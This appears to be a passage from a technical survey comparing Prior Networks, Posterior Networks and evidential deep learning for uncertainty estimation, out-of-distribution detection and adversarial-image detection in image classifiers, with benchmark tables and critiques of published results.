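Suppose there are 5,000 training images each of cats, dogs and ships. At a point where the densities are 0.02, 0.001 and 0, the pseudo-counts are 100, 5 and 0, and the concentrations are (101, 6, 1). At a point where every density is 10⁻⁸, the concentrations are almost exactly (1, 1, 1). Each density must integrate to one over the feature space, a constraint that ordinary evidential networks lack, so high values near the training data force low values elsewhere.

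The guarantee applies only to the feature space. If the encoder gives a house number the same features as a ship, the house number also gets the ship's pseudo-counts. The pseudo-counts also have no absolute scale, because they are based on densities, which depend on the units of the space. Halving all distances in a six-dimensional feature space multiplies every density by 64.

The next table gives AUPRs with the precision of the Dirichlet as the score and benign MNIST digits as positives. The Prior Networks used reverse KL with either uniform noise or Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) as outlier training data. K-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. The "unscaled" images have pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

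| OOD data | Prior Network, noise | Prior Network, clothing | Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-MNIST | 53.8 | 78.1 | 94.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.2 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| K-MNIST, unscaled | 8.9 | 9.1 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, unscaled | 9.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

The Prior Network was better only on the clothing images it had trained on. The advantage of a normalised density is clearest on the unscaled images, because they lie far outside the training range, where direct outputs can grow freely.

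The comparison on CIFAR-10 is less informative. With SVHN as OOD data, the Posterior Network had an AUPR of 77.7 and the Prior Network 49.4. But the Prior Network was trained with only noise as outliers and classified 64.8% of benign images correctly, whereas Malinin and Gales had reported 92.5% with CIFAR-100 as outliers. The Posterior Network's maximum probability also detected SVHN slightly better, at 80.2, than its precision (the total of its pseudo-counts), so the benefit on photographs didn't come specifically from that total.

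Charpentier and colleagues also tested the network without the flow, on a dataset of motor measurements with two classes left out as OOD data. AUPR fell from 88.7 to 31.2, but accuracy fell too, from 98.0% to 55.4%, so the network had stopped working in general.

### Why labels are not enough

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that minimising a loss on labels can't train a network to express its uncertainty accurately. Their simplest case is a coin with an unknown probability of heads. Each toss is sampled according to that probability, and with enough tosses a learner can estimate it accurately. Learning a distribution over the probability in the same way would require a sample of different probabilities, but the coin has only one. The spread of that distribution represents the learner's uncertainty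 about the coin, and the tosses don't provide a correct value for the spread.

An image classifier faces the same difficulty with less data, because each picture usually has only one label.

Ordinary cross-entropy leaves the Dirichlet's precision undetermined, so evidential and Posterior Networks average the loss over the Dirichlet instead. This does not reward the right spread either. By Jensen's inequality, the loss at the mean is never higher than the average loss when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy and squared error are. An infinitely sharp spike therefore minimizes the average loss, however little data there is.

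If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, Bayes' rule with a flat Dirichlet prior gives concentrations of (8, 4) for heads and tails. The average cross-entropy over this distribution is 0.655 per toss, compared with 0.611 for a distribution concentrated entirely at a 70% chance of heads. Minimising the loss therefore leads to complete certainty about the coin's bias after ten tosses.

The usual remedy is a penalty of weight λ on the KL-divergence between the output and the flat Dirichlet. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what the output should then be. For cross-entropy, the ideal concentrations are

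$$\alpha_c = 1 + \frac{P_c}{\lambda}$$

where P_c is again the probability of label c. With λ = 0.1, seven heads in ten tosses give (8, 4), which matches Bayes' rule. But 700 heads in 1,000 tosses also give (8, 4), whereas Bayes' rule gives the much sharper (701, 301). The two agree only if 1/λ equals the number of tosses. A developer could lower λ as the data grow, but Bengs and colleagues point out that somebody outside the learner would then be controlling its uncertainty.

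The same formula applies to the loss of Posterior Networks. Charpentier and colleagues used λ = 10⁻⁵, which makes the ideal precision about 100,000, although CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images. Their formula for the concentrations includes the number of training images, but the loss rewards densities that offset it.

### How strong is the evidence for the objection?

Shen and colleagues found that two of Bengs and colleagues' proofs took the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0, when it is minus infinity. The first theorem, that a penalty with too small a weight leaves the learner certain regardless of the data, fails once this is corrected. According to the second, the uncertainty never disappears if the weight is too large. Shen and colleagues show the stronger result that this happens with any positive weight.

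Bengs and colleagues' simulation also supports the objection less than they suggest. With a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the learned distribution, on a scale from 0 to about 10, fell from 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. For λ of 0.1 and above, the results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 both give an entropy of 8.19. This suggests the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, as a Bayesian prior would. Evidential losses apply it to every training example, so its influence does not shrink as the dataset grows.

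Shen and colleagues trained several kinds of network on progressively larger samples of real data and measured mutual information on held-out images. As the samples grew, accuracy rose but mutual information stayed almost constant. The networks' estimates of data uncertainty also changed with λ, although the ambiguity of the images did not.

The exact formula doesn't cover Sensoy and colleagues' original loss. That loss doesn't penalise evidence for the correct class, so an unambiguous image has no finite target. Shen and colleagues' version penalises evidence for every class, as Tang and colleagues' variational loss does. This penalty prevents unlimited evidence, but the target still doesn't depend on the amount of data.

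### Does the objection reach Prior Networks?

Apart from the outlier term, a reverse-KL Prior Network has the same loss as an evidential network trained with cross-entropy and the full penalty, with β in place of 1/λ. The ideal precision on a benign image is β + K, regardless of the number of training images. A sharp Dirichlet from a Prior Network is therefore no evidence that it had enough data to justify a confident prediction.

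The outlier term still matters because it lowers the ideal precision where outliers are relatively common. Without outlier data, the ideal precision is β + K at every input that could occur in the benign data, however rare, so an evidential network's ideal output gives no warning that an input is unusual. Any warning must come from how the real network extrapolates or from the limits a density model places on its output.

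### Ranking inputs without measuring ignorance

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues observe in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) that OOD detection needs only relative uncertainty. Stretching or shifting all the uncertainty scores together doesn't change the AUROC, so good detection results are compatible with the theoretical objection.

Shen and colleagues suggest viewing these networks as energy-based detectors. The energy of an input is −ln Σ e^{z_c}, which equals −ln α₀ when the concentrations are exponentials of the logits. Energy-based training pushes the energy below one margin for benign inputs and above another for outliers, and Prior Network targets have much the same effect. On CIFAR-10, detection generally improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. A wider gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs would explain this, not a more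 accurate measure of what the network knows.

If only the ranking matters, as this defence holds, a vacuity of 0.2 has no meaning by itself. The developer must use data to choose a threshold for each network, and nobody can use the score to decide whether a network has seen enough examples. Jürgens and colleagues define a standard that would support such uses. A faithful Dirichlet would match the spread of predictions for one input across many networks, each trained on a newly collected training set of the same size. They found that evidential training does not generally produce such a Dirichlet.

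Ranking inputs by vacuity is also valid only if the number of classes, K, is the same for every input. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) demonstrated this with a language model that answers multiple-choice questions, where each answer option is a class. The model was trained on science questions with four options. The published code for an evidential method treated a second set of science questions as having five options, although 99.5% of them had four. For standard evidential training, correcting this setting without retraining the model lowered vacuity's AUROC from 85.5 to 54.6. For the newer method that the code accompanied, the AUROC dropped from 96.1 to 59.6.

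In a separate implementation, McNamara changed only the numerator of the vacuity formula, K/α₀, which multiplied every OOD input's vacuity by 5/4 and raised the AUROC from 49.4 to 84.0. Adding an option without evidence to both datasets left the ranking unchanged, as expected from a short proof. Once the setting was right, vacuity still separated mathematics questions from the training subject with an AUROC of 91.8.

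An image classifier has the same classes for every input, so this mistake doesn't carry over directly, as McNamara notes. But vacuities from classifiers with different numbers of classes still aren't comparable. Evidence of 40 for a single class gives a vacuity of 0.2 with ten classes and 0.71 with a hundred.

### Getting a target from several networks

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to using a single set of weights and recommend distillation. This trains one network to match the spread of several networks' predictions for each image, a target that labels don't provide. A 2023 follow-up from Bengs's group argued that virtually no loss based on labels can reward a distribution over class probabilities that faithfully represents the network's uncertainty. Shen and colleagues reply that this result doesn't apply to distillation, because its loss compares the output with a known distribution.

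They trained networks on random subsets of the data and distilled them in this way. Unlike networks trained with the other evidential methods, the distilled network became less uncertain about benign inputs as the training set grew. It was also among the best at detecting OOD inputs and classification errors, especially on CIFAR-100, where Posterior Networks and Prior Networks had no clear advantage over a plain evidential loss. The method needs no outlier examples and only one network at test time, but the developer must first train all the networks to be distilled.

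## How much does the training improve out-of-distribution detection?

Training on outliers usually helps a network detect OOD images, but the size of the gain depends on the outliers and on the test. In one set of experiments by Malinin and Gales, Prior Networks scored up to 14 AUROC points higher than an ensemble of five ordinary networks, but in one case they scored 19 points lower. Later results vary even more, and few separate the benefit of a method from that of the extra data.

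### The original Prior Network tests

In 2018, Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, which has different classes, as outlier training data. The table gives AUROCs on unattacked images. The detection score is entropy for the ordinary network and dropout, and differential entropy for the Prior Network.

| OOD data | Ordinary network | Monte-Carlo dropout | Prior Network |
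|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, used in training | 87.2 | 87.5 | 95.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.6 |

Given pairs of one house number and one benign image, the ordinary network ranked 9.2% the wrong way round and the Prior Network 1.5%. The improvement on LSUN was smaller, from 8.6% to 5.4%. Malinin and Gales were most impressed by the TinyImageNet result, because those photographs resemble CIFAR-10's. But they also resemble the CIFAR-100 images that the Prior Network had trained on as outliers.

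The Prior Network also did clearly better than an ordinary network when SVHN was the benign data and CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers. It scored between 99.8 and 100.0 on four collections of photographs, compared with 93.4 to 94.2 for the ordinary network. House numbers look so different from other photographs that training with one collection as outliers is apparently enough for the network to detect the others.

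The 2019 experiments compared Prior Networks trained with forward and reverse KL divergence against an ensemble, using mutual information as the detection score. The ranges are two standard deviations over five training runs.

| Benign data | Outlier training data | OOD data | Ensemble of 5 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 ± 1.1 | 98.2 ± 1.1 |
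| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 ± 1.7 | 95.7 ± 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 95.7 ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | 78.9 | – | 84.8 ± 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 85.6 | – | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 ± 0.4 |

### A failure on similar photographs

The CIFAR-100 network detected LSUN scenes perfectly in all five runs but did little better than chance on CIFAR-10. The ensemble did much better on CIFAR-10, although it had trained on no outliers.

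Malinin and Gales blamed the classifier and the choice of outliers rather than the loss. Weak classification is unlikely to be the main cause, because the ensemble was only slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 but much better at detecting CIFAR-10.

The outliers are a more plausible cause. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of the same large collection of tiny photographs, while TinyImageNet and LSUN images are larger and have to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A network that had learned to recognise traces of the shrinking would detect LSUN perfectly and miss CIFAR-10, which is what happened. This explanation is a guess, since Malinin and Gales did not test it.

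They expected a more suitable set of outliers to help, but variety alone may not be enough. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 with Bitterwolf and colleagues' millions of varied outliers were still worse than an ordinary network at detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution.

### Comparisons with the same outliers

The ordinary networks, dropout and the ensemble were all trained only on benign images, so each gap between them and a Prior Network combines the effect of the outlier data with the effect of the Dirichlet output and its loss. Separating the two effects requires training every method in a comparison on the same outliers.

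In Malinin and Gales's 2019 experiments, only the two KL losses meet this condition. Reverse KL scored about three to four points higher than forward KL on LSUN and TinyImageNet, but the difference on SVHN was well within the variation between runs. The 2018 network, which combined forward KL with cross-entropy, scored 98.2, 94.4 and 94.3 on the same three datasets using mutual information. These scores are within 1.5 points of reverse KL's, so adding cross-entropy may close much of the gap between forward and reverse KL, although the 2018 and 2019 networks also had different targets and training schedules.

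Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training with an extra class for outliers and training for uniform outputs on outliers gave almost equal gains when both used the same outliers. This suggests that the data matter more than the loss, although they did not test a Prior Network.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) found large differences between methods trained on the same outliers. The networks classified photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. All of them started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects that ordinary ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel.

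| Method | Outliers in training | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | Accuracy on leaves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | no | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 93.4 |
| Energy, same network | no | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 | 93.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | no | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 94.2 |
| Uniform outputs | yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Energy training | yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
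| Extra class | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.4 |

Energy training is the closest of these methods to a Prior Network. It rejected far more flowers, the OOD images most like leaves, than uniform outputs did. At the threshold that accepted 95% of leaves, the network with uniform outputs accepted 85% of the flowers and the network with energy training accepted 21%.

Training with an extra class gave almost perfect detection, but Shah treated it as an approximate upper bound and left it out of the ranking because it used labelled outliers. That is a weak reason, since uniform-output training and energy training also treated the same 1,600 images as outliers.

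The extra class doesn't account for the whole improvement. The extra-class network also had a separate yes-or-no output for each class and trained from the original ImageNet weights, whereas the other two methods adjusted a finished leaf classifier. Separate outputs alone raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5 to 79.4 without training on any outliers. The task may also suit an extra class unusually well, because the benign images are all close-ups of apple leaves. Separating those from everything else is probably easier than separating ten kinds of everyday object from all other objects.

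### The same test with a much lower score

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test with CIFAR-100 as the Prior Network's training outliers. Before any attack, the Prior Network had an AUPR of 54.4. The three other models, trained without outliers, scored 81.8 (Posterior Network), 82.8 (distilled ensemble) and 80.3 (evidential network).

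The choice of metric explains only part of the contrast with the earlier 98.5. Kopetzki and colleagues describe the OOD images as the positives, but the lowest value in their results, 15.4, is exactly the minimum for 10,000 CIFAR-10 positives and 26,032 SVHN negatives. Chance level would then be about 28, so an AUPR of 54.4 is less poor than it looks. However, they also measured AUROCs, and the gap remains:

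| Benign data | Prior Network's outliers | OOD data | Prior Network | Posterior Network | Distilled ensemble | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | clothing | Japanese characters | 99.8 | 91.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 62.4 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| Motor measurements | one held-out class | two other classes | 28.1 | 85.3 | 21.0 | 74.2 |
| Outdoor image regions | windows | sky | 17.1 | 99.2 | 4.1 | 91.2 |

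The Prior Network's score of 62.4 is 36 points below the 98.2 that Malinin and Gales obtained with reverse KL, although both teams used the VGG-16 architecture and the same outliers. A failure to train can't explain most of this gap, because the network classified 88.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, in line with the methods it was compared with.

The target concentrations are one possible explanation. Kopetzki and colleagues usually gave the correct class a target of 10, while Malinin and Gales used 101. With ten classes, a target of 10 means the precision should be 19 on benign images and 10 on outliers, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 11. The smaller gap leaves less room for error. But Malinin and Gales's CIFAR-100 network had a similar ratio and still scored 84.8 on SVHN, so the targets are probably not the whole explanation.

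Another possible explanation is the direction of the KL-divergence, because the paper's text describes reverse KL while the formula in its appendix is forward KL. The direction alone explains little, since Malinin and Gales's forward-KL network scored 97.8. Kopetzki and colleagues also stopped training once the loss no longer improved, whereas Malinin and Gales trained for a fixed number of passes. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

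Results on handwriting also suggest that a Prior Network's published score depends as much on one team's settings as on the method. In Charpentier and colleagues' earlier paper, a Prior Network trained with clothing pictures as outliers had an AUPR of 78.1 on Japanese characters. In Kopetzki and colleagues' later paper, which shares three authors with the first, a network trained with the same kind of outliers scored 99.6 on the same test. The earlier score used precision and the later one differential entropy, but the Posterior Network's score barely changed between the two papers, from 94.6 to 94.5.

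The last two rows of the table show how detection can fail when the training outliers come from a single class. A network trained with windows as outliers gave most of the sky regions lower uncertainty than benign regions. The distilled ensemble did even worse without training outliers, so the choice of outliers can't be the only problem on these datasets.

### Where should the outliers come from?

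Ideally, the outliers would surround the benign data, like the thin shell in Malinin and Gales's artificial dataset. If the clusters in that dataset had not overlapped, they would also have needed outliers in the gaps between clusters. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it can differ from the benign data in thousands of independent directions, and no practical set of images could form such a shell.

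Generating outliers near the edge of the benign data is a partial substitute. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales fitted a factor-analysis model, which describes each digit by 50 hidden numbers plus noise. They drew those numbers from a wider range than the digits occupy, to push the generated images towards that edge. The Prior Network trained on these images scored 100.0 on house numbers and on CIFAR-10 photographs, both converted to small grey images. They did not try to generate outliers for more complex photographs and used existing datasets instead.

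Later methods start from real outliers and improve them. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes some that select the outliers closest to the boundary and others that blend outliers with training images pixel by pixel. DivOE adds adversarial changes to the outliers to extend their range, and DREAM-OOD generates realistic images with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators.

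The researchers' own method, RecOE, uses the outliers differently. It learns two small sets of directions in the network's feature space, one that reconstructs benign features well and one that reconstructs outlier features well. At test time, the detector compares the two reconstruction errors. They reported clear gains over recent methods, but the second set of directions still represents only the outliers available in training.

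Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested how far an extra class generalises beyond the outliers used in training. They trained a network on the CIFAR-100 classes for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. They then tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes and used a language model's representations of the class names to measure how close each was to the training classes.

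The extra class detected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did not reliably detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues concluded that the method works only when the training outliers closely resemble the OOD test images.

This fits the formula for the extra class's ideal output, but the experiment is an extreme case because the outliers cover only two kinds of object. Similarity between names is also only a rough guide to similarity between pictures. For example, the word "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" because of computer mice, although the pictures show animals.

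Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their extra class on much broader outliers, and the contrast between their results on house numbers and CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern in a milder form.

### What the outliers can cost

A detector can also become too sensitive. Malinin and Gales tested their MNIST network on OOD data that included Semeion, another set of handwritten digits, which differs from MNIST mainly in having no border around each digit. The Prior Network detected these images with an AUROC of 99.7, compared with 92.9 for an ordinary network. This counts as a success on the benchmark, but a user would probably prefer the network to classify the digits than to flag them as OOD.

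Li and colleagues measured the effect of uniform-output training by training two networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with outliers from TIN-597. They followed the set-up of OpenOOD, a benchmark that tests many detection methods in the same way. Outlier training improved detection on most datasets with new classes. It did not help on MNIST digits, probably because they look so unlike the photographs used as outliers.

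The outlier-trained network was also less accurate than the ordinary network, by more than 10% on images that showed known classes in an altered style or quality. Its accuracy was lower on benign images too. Malinin and Gales found no loss on benign images in their reverse-KL experiments, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found no notable loss. Those studies measured accuracy on benign test images, so they would not have detected a loss on altered ones.

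### Scores computed on an unchanged network

The alternative is a post-hoc score, which is computed from a trained classifier without retraining it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes that such scores work with any model, leave its accuracy on benign data intact and avoid the expense of retraining large systems. According to *RankOOD* (2025), methods that train with outliers often achieve the strongest results, but they risk overfitting to those outliers and need a varied and representative set, which may not exist.

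Post-hoc scores can only use what the classifier has already learned. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, a score based on distance in its feature space had an AUROC of only 53.7. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network represented the two animals almost identically.

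To find out how much of this problem remains in larger networks, Li and colleagues used ImageNet as benign data and ImageNet-OOD, photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as OOD data. They trained a linear classifier on each network's features to separate the two, using labelled examples of both. A real detector wouldn't have these examples, so they treated the classifier's AUROC as an upper limit for post-hoc scores. Even for the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained on a vast collection of unlabelled images, this limit was more than five points below a perfect AUROC. The best of six post-hoc scores fell below the limit for every network they tested.

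Li and colleagues call the error above the ceiling irreducible, but this is true only if the features stay the same, and strictly only for linear separation. Training with outliers changes the features, so it could in principle do better. However, when Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, detection improved on ImageNet-OOD but got worse on textures and on photographs of wild species. What a network learns from one kind of outlier may therefore not help it detect another.

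Large pretrained networks nevertheless reach high scores without any outlier data. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results with ImageNet as the benign data and four OOD collections of wild species, scenes and textures. A DINOv2-based detector that scored each image by its distance to the nearest training images had an average AUROC of 92.2. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, reached 90.8 by comparing each image with the names of the known classes. At thresholds that accepted 95% of benign images, the DINOv2-based detector still accepted 28% of OOD images, and CLIP accepted 43%.

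These averages aren't directly comparable with the Prior Network results on CIFAR-10, because the images, classes and networks all differ. They also don't show whether outlier training would further improve the same large networks. In Shah's experiment, outlier training greatly improved a much smaller pretrained network, but that network had unusual room for improvement because its post-hoc scores on cars and flowers were close to or below chance.

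Scenes and textures are also easier to detect than unfamiliar objects that resemble the known ones. *BootOOD* (2025) states that post-hoc scores often plateau on such objects. Outlier training does not consistently help with them either. It helped CIFAR-10 networks detect CIFAR-100 images when those were the training outliers, but made CIFAR-100 networks worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

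## How are Prior Networks trained to flag adversarial inputs?

Malinin and Gales (2018) argued in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial images usually count as OOD, even though they still show a known class, and that a Prior Network can therefore learn to flag them. They tried one training method in 2018 and another in 2019.

### The manifold argument

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Malinin and Gales describe natural images as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel combinations. CIFAR-10 photographs cover one part of this surface, and images from other datasets cover other parts. A small adversarial change will probably push an image off the surface.

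A classifier's class boundaries also extend off the surface, where no training image constrains them. A photograph of a ship may be far from the nearest boundary along the surface but very close to one in another direction. A network that was uncertain everywhere except near the benign data would flag an image that had crossed such a boundary. The idea builds on research with dropout. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) offered evidence that uncertainty about the model could identify adversarial images, although some measures reacted the same way to harmless blends of two images.

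Experiments in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also support this geometry. Researchers attacked images of handwritten characters and then looked for the closest point on the manifold to each attacked image. That point was almost always the original image, which means that the attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured how far a network's classes extend by adjusting random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. For the most robust networks tested, they still varied in about 250. A Prior Network would have to replace this confidence with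 uncertainty in almost every direction, but training outliers such as CIFAR-100 photographs cover very few of those directions because they also lie on the surface of natural images.

Malinin and Gales acknowledged an exception for on-manifold attacks, in which a small change turns one natural image into another that the network misclassifies. They considered these attacks unavoidable because any model misclassifies some natural images, and overlap between the classes limits how low its error rate can go. But an error rate describes randomly drawn images, whereas an attacker searches for the worst image within reach, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee that these attacks are rare.

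Testing this is difficult because nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural images. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) avoided the problem by using artificial data on a sphere, where moving a point along the surface never changes its correct class. For other data, researchers have to approximate the manifold, for example with a generative model. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks restricted to such approximations succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. The exception may therefore be larger than Malinin and Gales's argument suggests.

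### What the attacker has to preserve

An attacker can fool a detector that uses an ordinary classifier's confidence by making the probability of a wrong class high enough. If the detector uses a Prior Network's mutual information, the attacker also has to control the overall level of the logits.

Suppose a Prior Network gives a benign image of a cat concentrations of (101, 1, 1) for cat, dog and ship, which correspond to logits of about (4.6, 0, 0). An attack that changes the logits to (0, 4.6, 0) changes the prediction from cat to dog without changing any uncertainty measure. If the attack produces logits of (−4, 0.6, −4) instead, the network still gives "dog" a probability of 98%, but the precision drops from 103 to 1.9 and the mutual information rises from 0.008 to 0.067. A detector with a mutual information threshold between these two values would reject the image.

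Malinin and Gales concluded that an attack on a Prior Network must satisfy more constraints than an attack on a network that uses confidence, but the difference is smaller in practice than this suggests. A detector with a single threshold rejects only inputs whose uncertainty is too high, so the attacker doesn't have to reproduce the original logits. Any sufficiently sharp Dirichlet distribution concentrated on the wrong class will pass. Training therefore has to leave as few inputs as possible that produce such a distribution and that the attacker can reach.

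### The 2018 recipe: a flat target

In 2018, Malinin and Gales added adversarial images to the CIFAR-100 photographs they were already using as outliers. They generated new adversarial images during training with untargeted FGSM, which takes one step away from the correct class, and varied the step size at random. Both kinds of outlier had the flat Dirichlet as their target, and the loss was still the forward KL-divergence. The network thus learned to treat an adversarial image of a ship like a photograph of an unknown object, with no preference for "ship".

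Training with the extra outliers did not visibly hurt performance on unattacked images. Test error was 8.2%, compared with 8.5% for the Prior Network trained without them, and detection of unfamiliar photographs was the same or slightly better.

In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) later used flat targets in a detector of malicious Windows programs. Realistic OOD programs are hard to find, so they attacked the feature lists of known programs with the C&W method and used the altered lists as their only outlier data. They then tested the network on newer programs and on packed ones, whose code is compressed or disguised, but not on adversarial inputs. An ensemble handled these shifts better than the Prior Network did, and the researchers suspected that the outlier data were the reason.

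### The 2019 recipe: the correct class with low precision

A flat target discards the fact that an attacked ship is still a ship. In 2019, after switching to the reverse KL-divergence, Malinin and Gales used this information. Both benign and adversarial images had a target that favoured the correct class, but β was 100 for benign images and only 1 for adversarial ones. With ten classes, the targets are:

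| Image | Concentrations | Precision | Probability of correct class | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (101, 1, …, 1) | 110 | 92% | 0.035 |
| Adversarial, 2019 recipe | (2, 1, …, 1) | 11 | 18% | 0.34 |
| Adversarial, 2018 recipe | (1, 1, …, 1) | 10 | 10% | 0.37 |

The 2019 target is nearly as flat as the 2018 one, but it gives the correct class the highest probability. A network that reached this target would both classify the attacked image correctly and flag it. Malinin and Gales described the method as a generalisation of adversarial training, which trains a network only to predict the correct label. A developer who already uses adversarial training would only need to change the loss.

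The training attacks also changed: the 2018 attack only moved the prediction away from the right class, whereas the new one pushes it towards a confident wrong answer. For each image, the developer picks a wrong class at random and takes one FGSM step towards a sharp Dirichlet at that class's corner. The step sizes came from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels, out of a pixel's 256.

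When the step is tiny, the attacked image is practically the same as the benign one, so the network can't match both targets. The reverse loss then averages them. Malinin and Gales gave adversarial images a weight of γ = 30. If an image is equally likely to be benign or attacked, the correct class's target is therefore (101 + 30 × 2)/31, or about 5.2, which is much closer to the adversarial target of 2 than to the benign target of 101.

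The Prior Networks in the 2019 adversarial tests were trained only on benign and adversarial images, without the CIFAR-100 outliers used in 2018. The 2019 OOD results therefore come from different networks.

### The joint success rate

An attack on a system with a detector succeeds only if it changes the label and also escapes detection. Earlier papers on detection usually measured the two separately, which makes it hard to compare a network that resists attacks with one that detects them. Malinin and Gales combined them in one number. Let U be the uncertainty score and T the threshold above which the system rejects an input. For N attacked images x′₁ to x′_N, the share of attacks that succeed on both counts is

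$$J(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{attack } i \text{ changes the label and } U(x'_i) < T\big]$$

Raising the threshold lets more attacks through but rejects fewer benign images. The joint success rate is J(T) at the threshold T where J(T) equals the share of benign images rejected.

For example, two networks might each face 60 attacks and 60 benign images. Every attack changes the first network's label, but only 12 change the second's. In both cases, the successful attacks have the same spread of uncertainty scores as the benign images, so the detector is useless.

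| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that change the label | 60 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| AUROC on those attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Benign images rejected | 30 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Attacks that change the label and escape | 30 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Joint success rate | 50% | 17% |

The AUROC is the same for both networks because, unlike the joint success rate, it doesn't account for the 48 failed attacks on the second network.

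The example also shows why an attacker who imitates benign images perfectly can reach a joint success rate of at most 50%. The rate can exceed 50% only if the model is less uncertain about attacked images than about benign ones. At a rate of 90%, the threshold rejects 90% of benign images and still lets 90% of attacks through. Even at a rate of 15%, the system rejects 15% of its benign inputs, and a more lenient threshold would let more attacks through.

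### Attacks that ignore the detector

In 2018, Malinin and Gales trained five networks of each of four kinds of CIFAR-10 system, starting from different weights. They attacked them with FGSM and two ten-step iterative attacks. The basic iterative method repeats small FGSM steps, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. These attacks tried only to change the predicted label. The detection score was entropy for the ordinary network and mutual information for the others.

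| System | Highest joint success rate, iterative attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | over 90% |
| Monte-Carlo dropout | over 90% |
| Prior Network, CIFAR-100 as outliers | 80% |
| Prior Network, CIFAR-100 and FGSM as outliers | 15% |

All four systems handled FGSM. Against the iterative attacks, the first two failed even when the changes were small, while the basic Prior Network had its worst result at a limit of 30 brightness levels. Malinin and Gales attributed its weakness to outliers that all lay on the manifold. The network trained on FGSM images did far better, although it wasn't trained on iterative attacks, and its 15% occurred only in a narrow range of attack strengths.

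The comparison does not show how much of this improvement comes from the Dirichlet output, because only the last network was trained on adversarial images. An ordinary network with adversarial training might also have improved a great deal.

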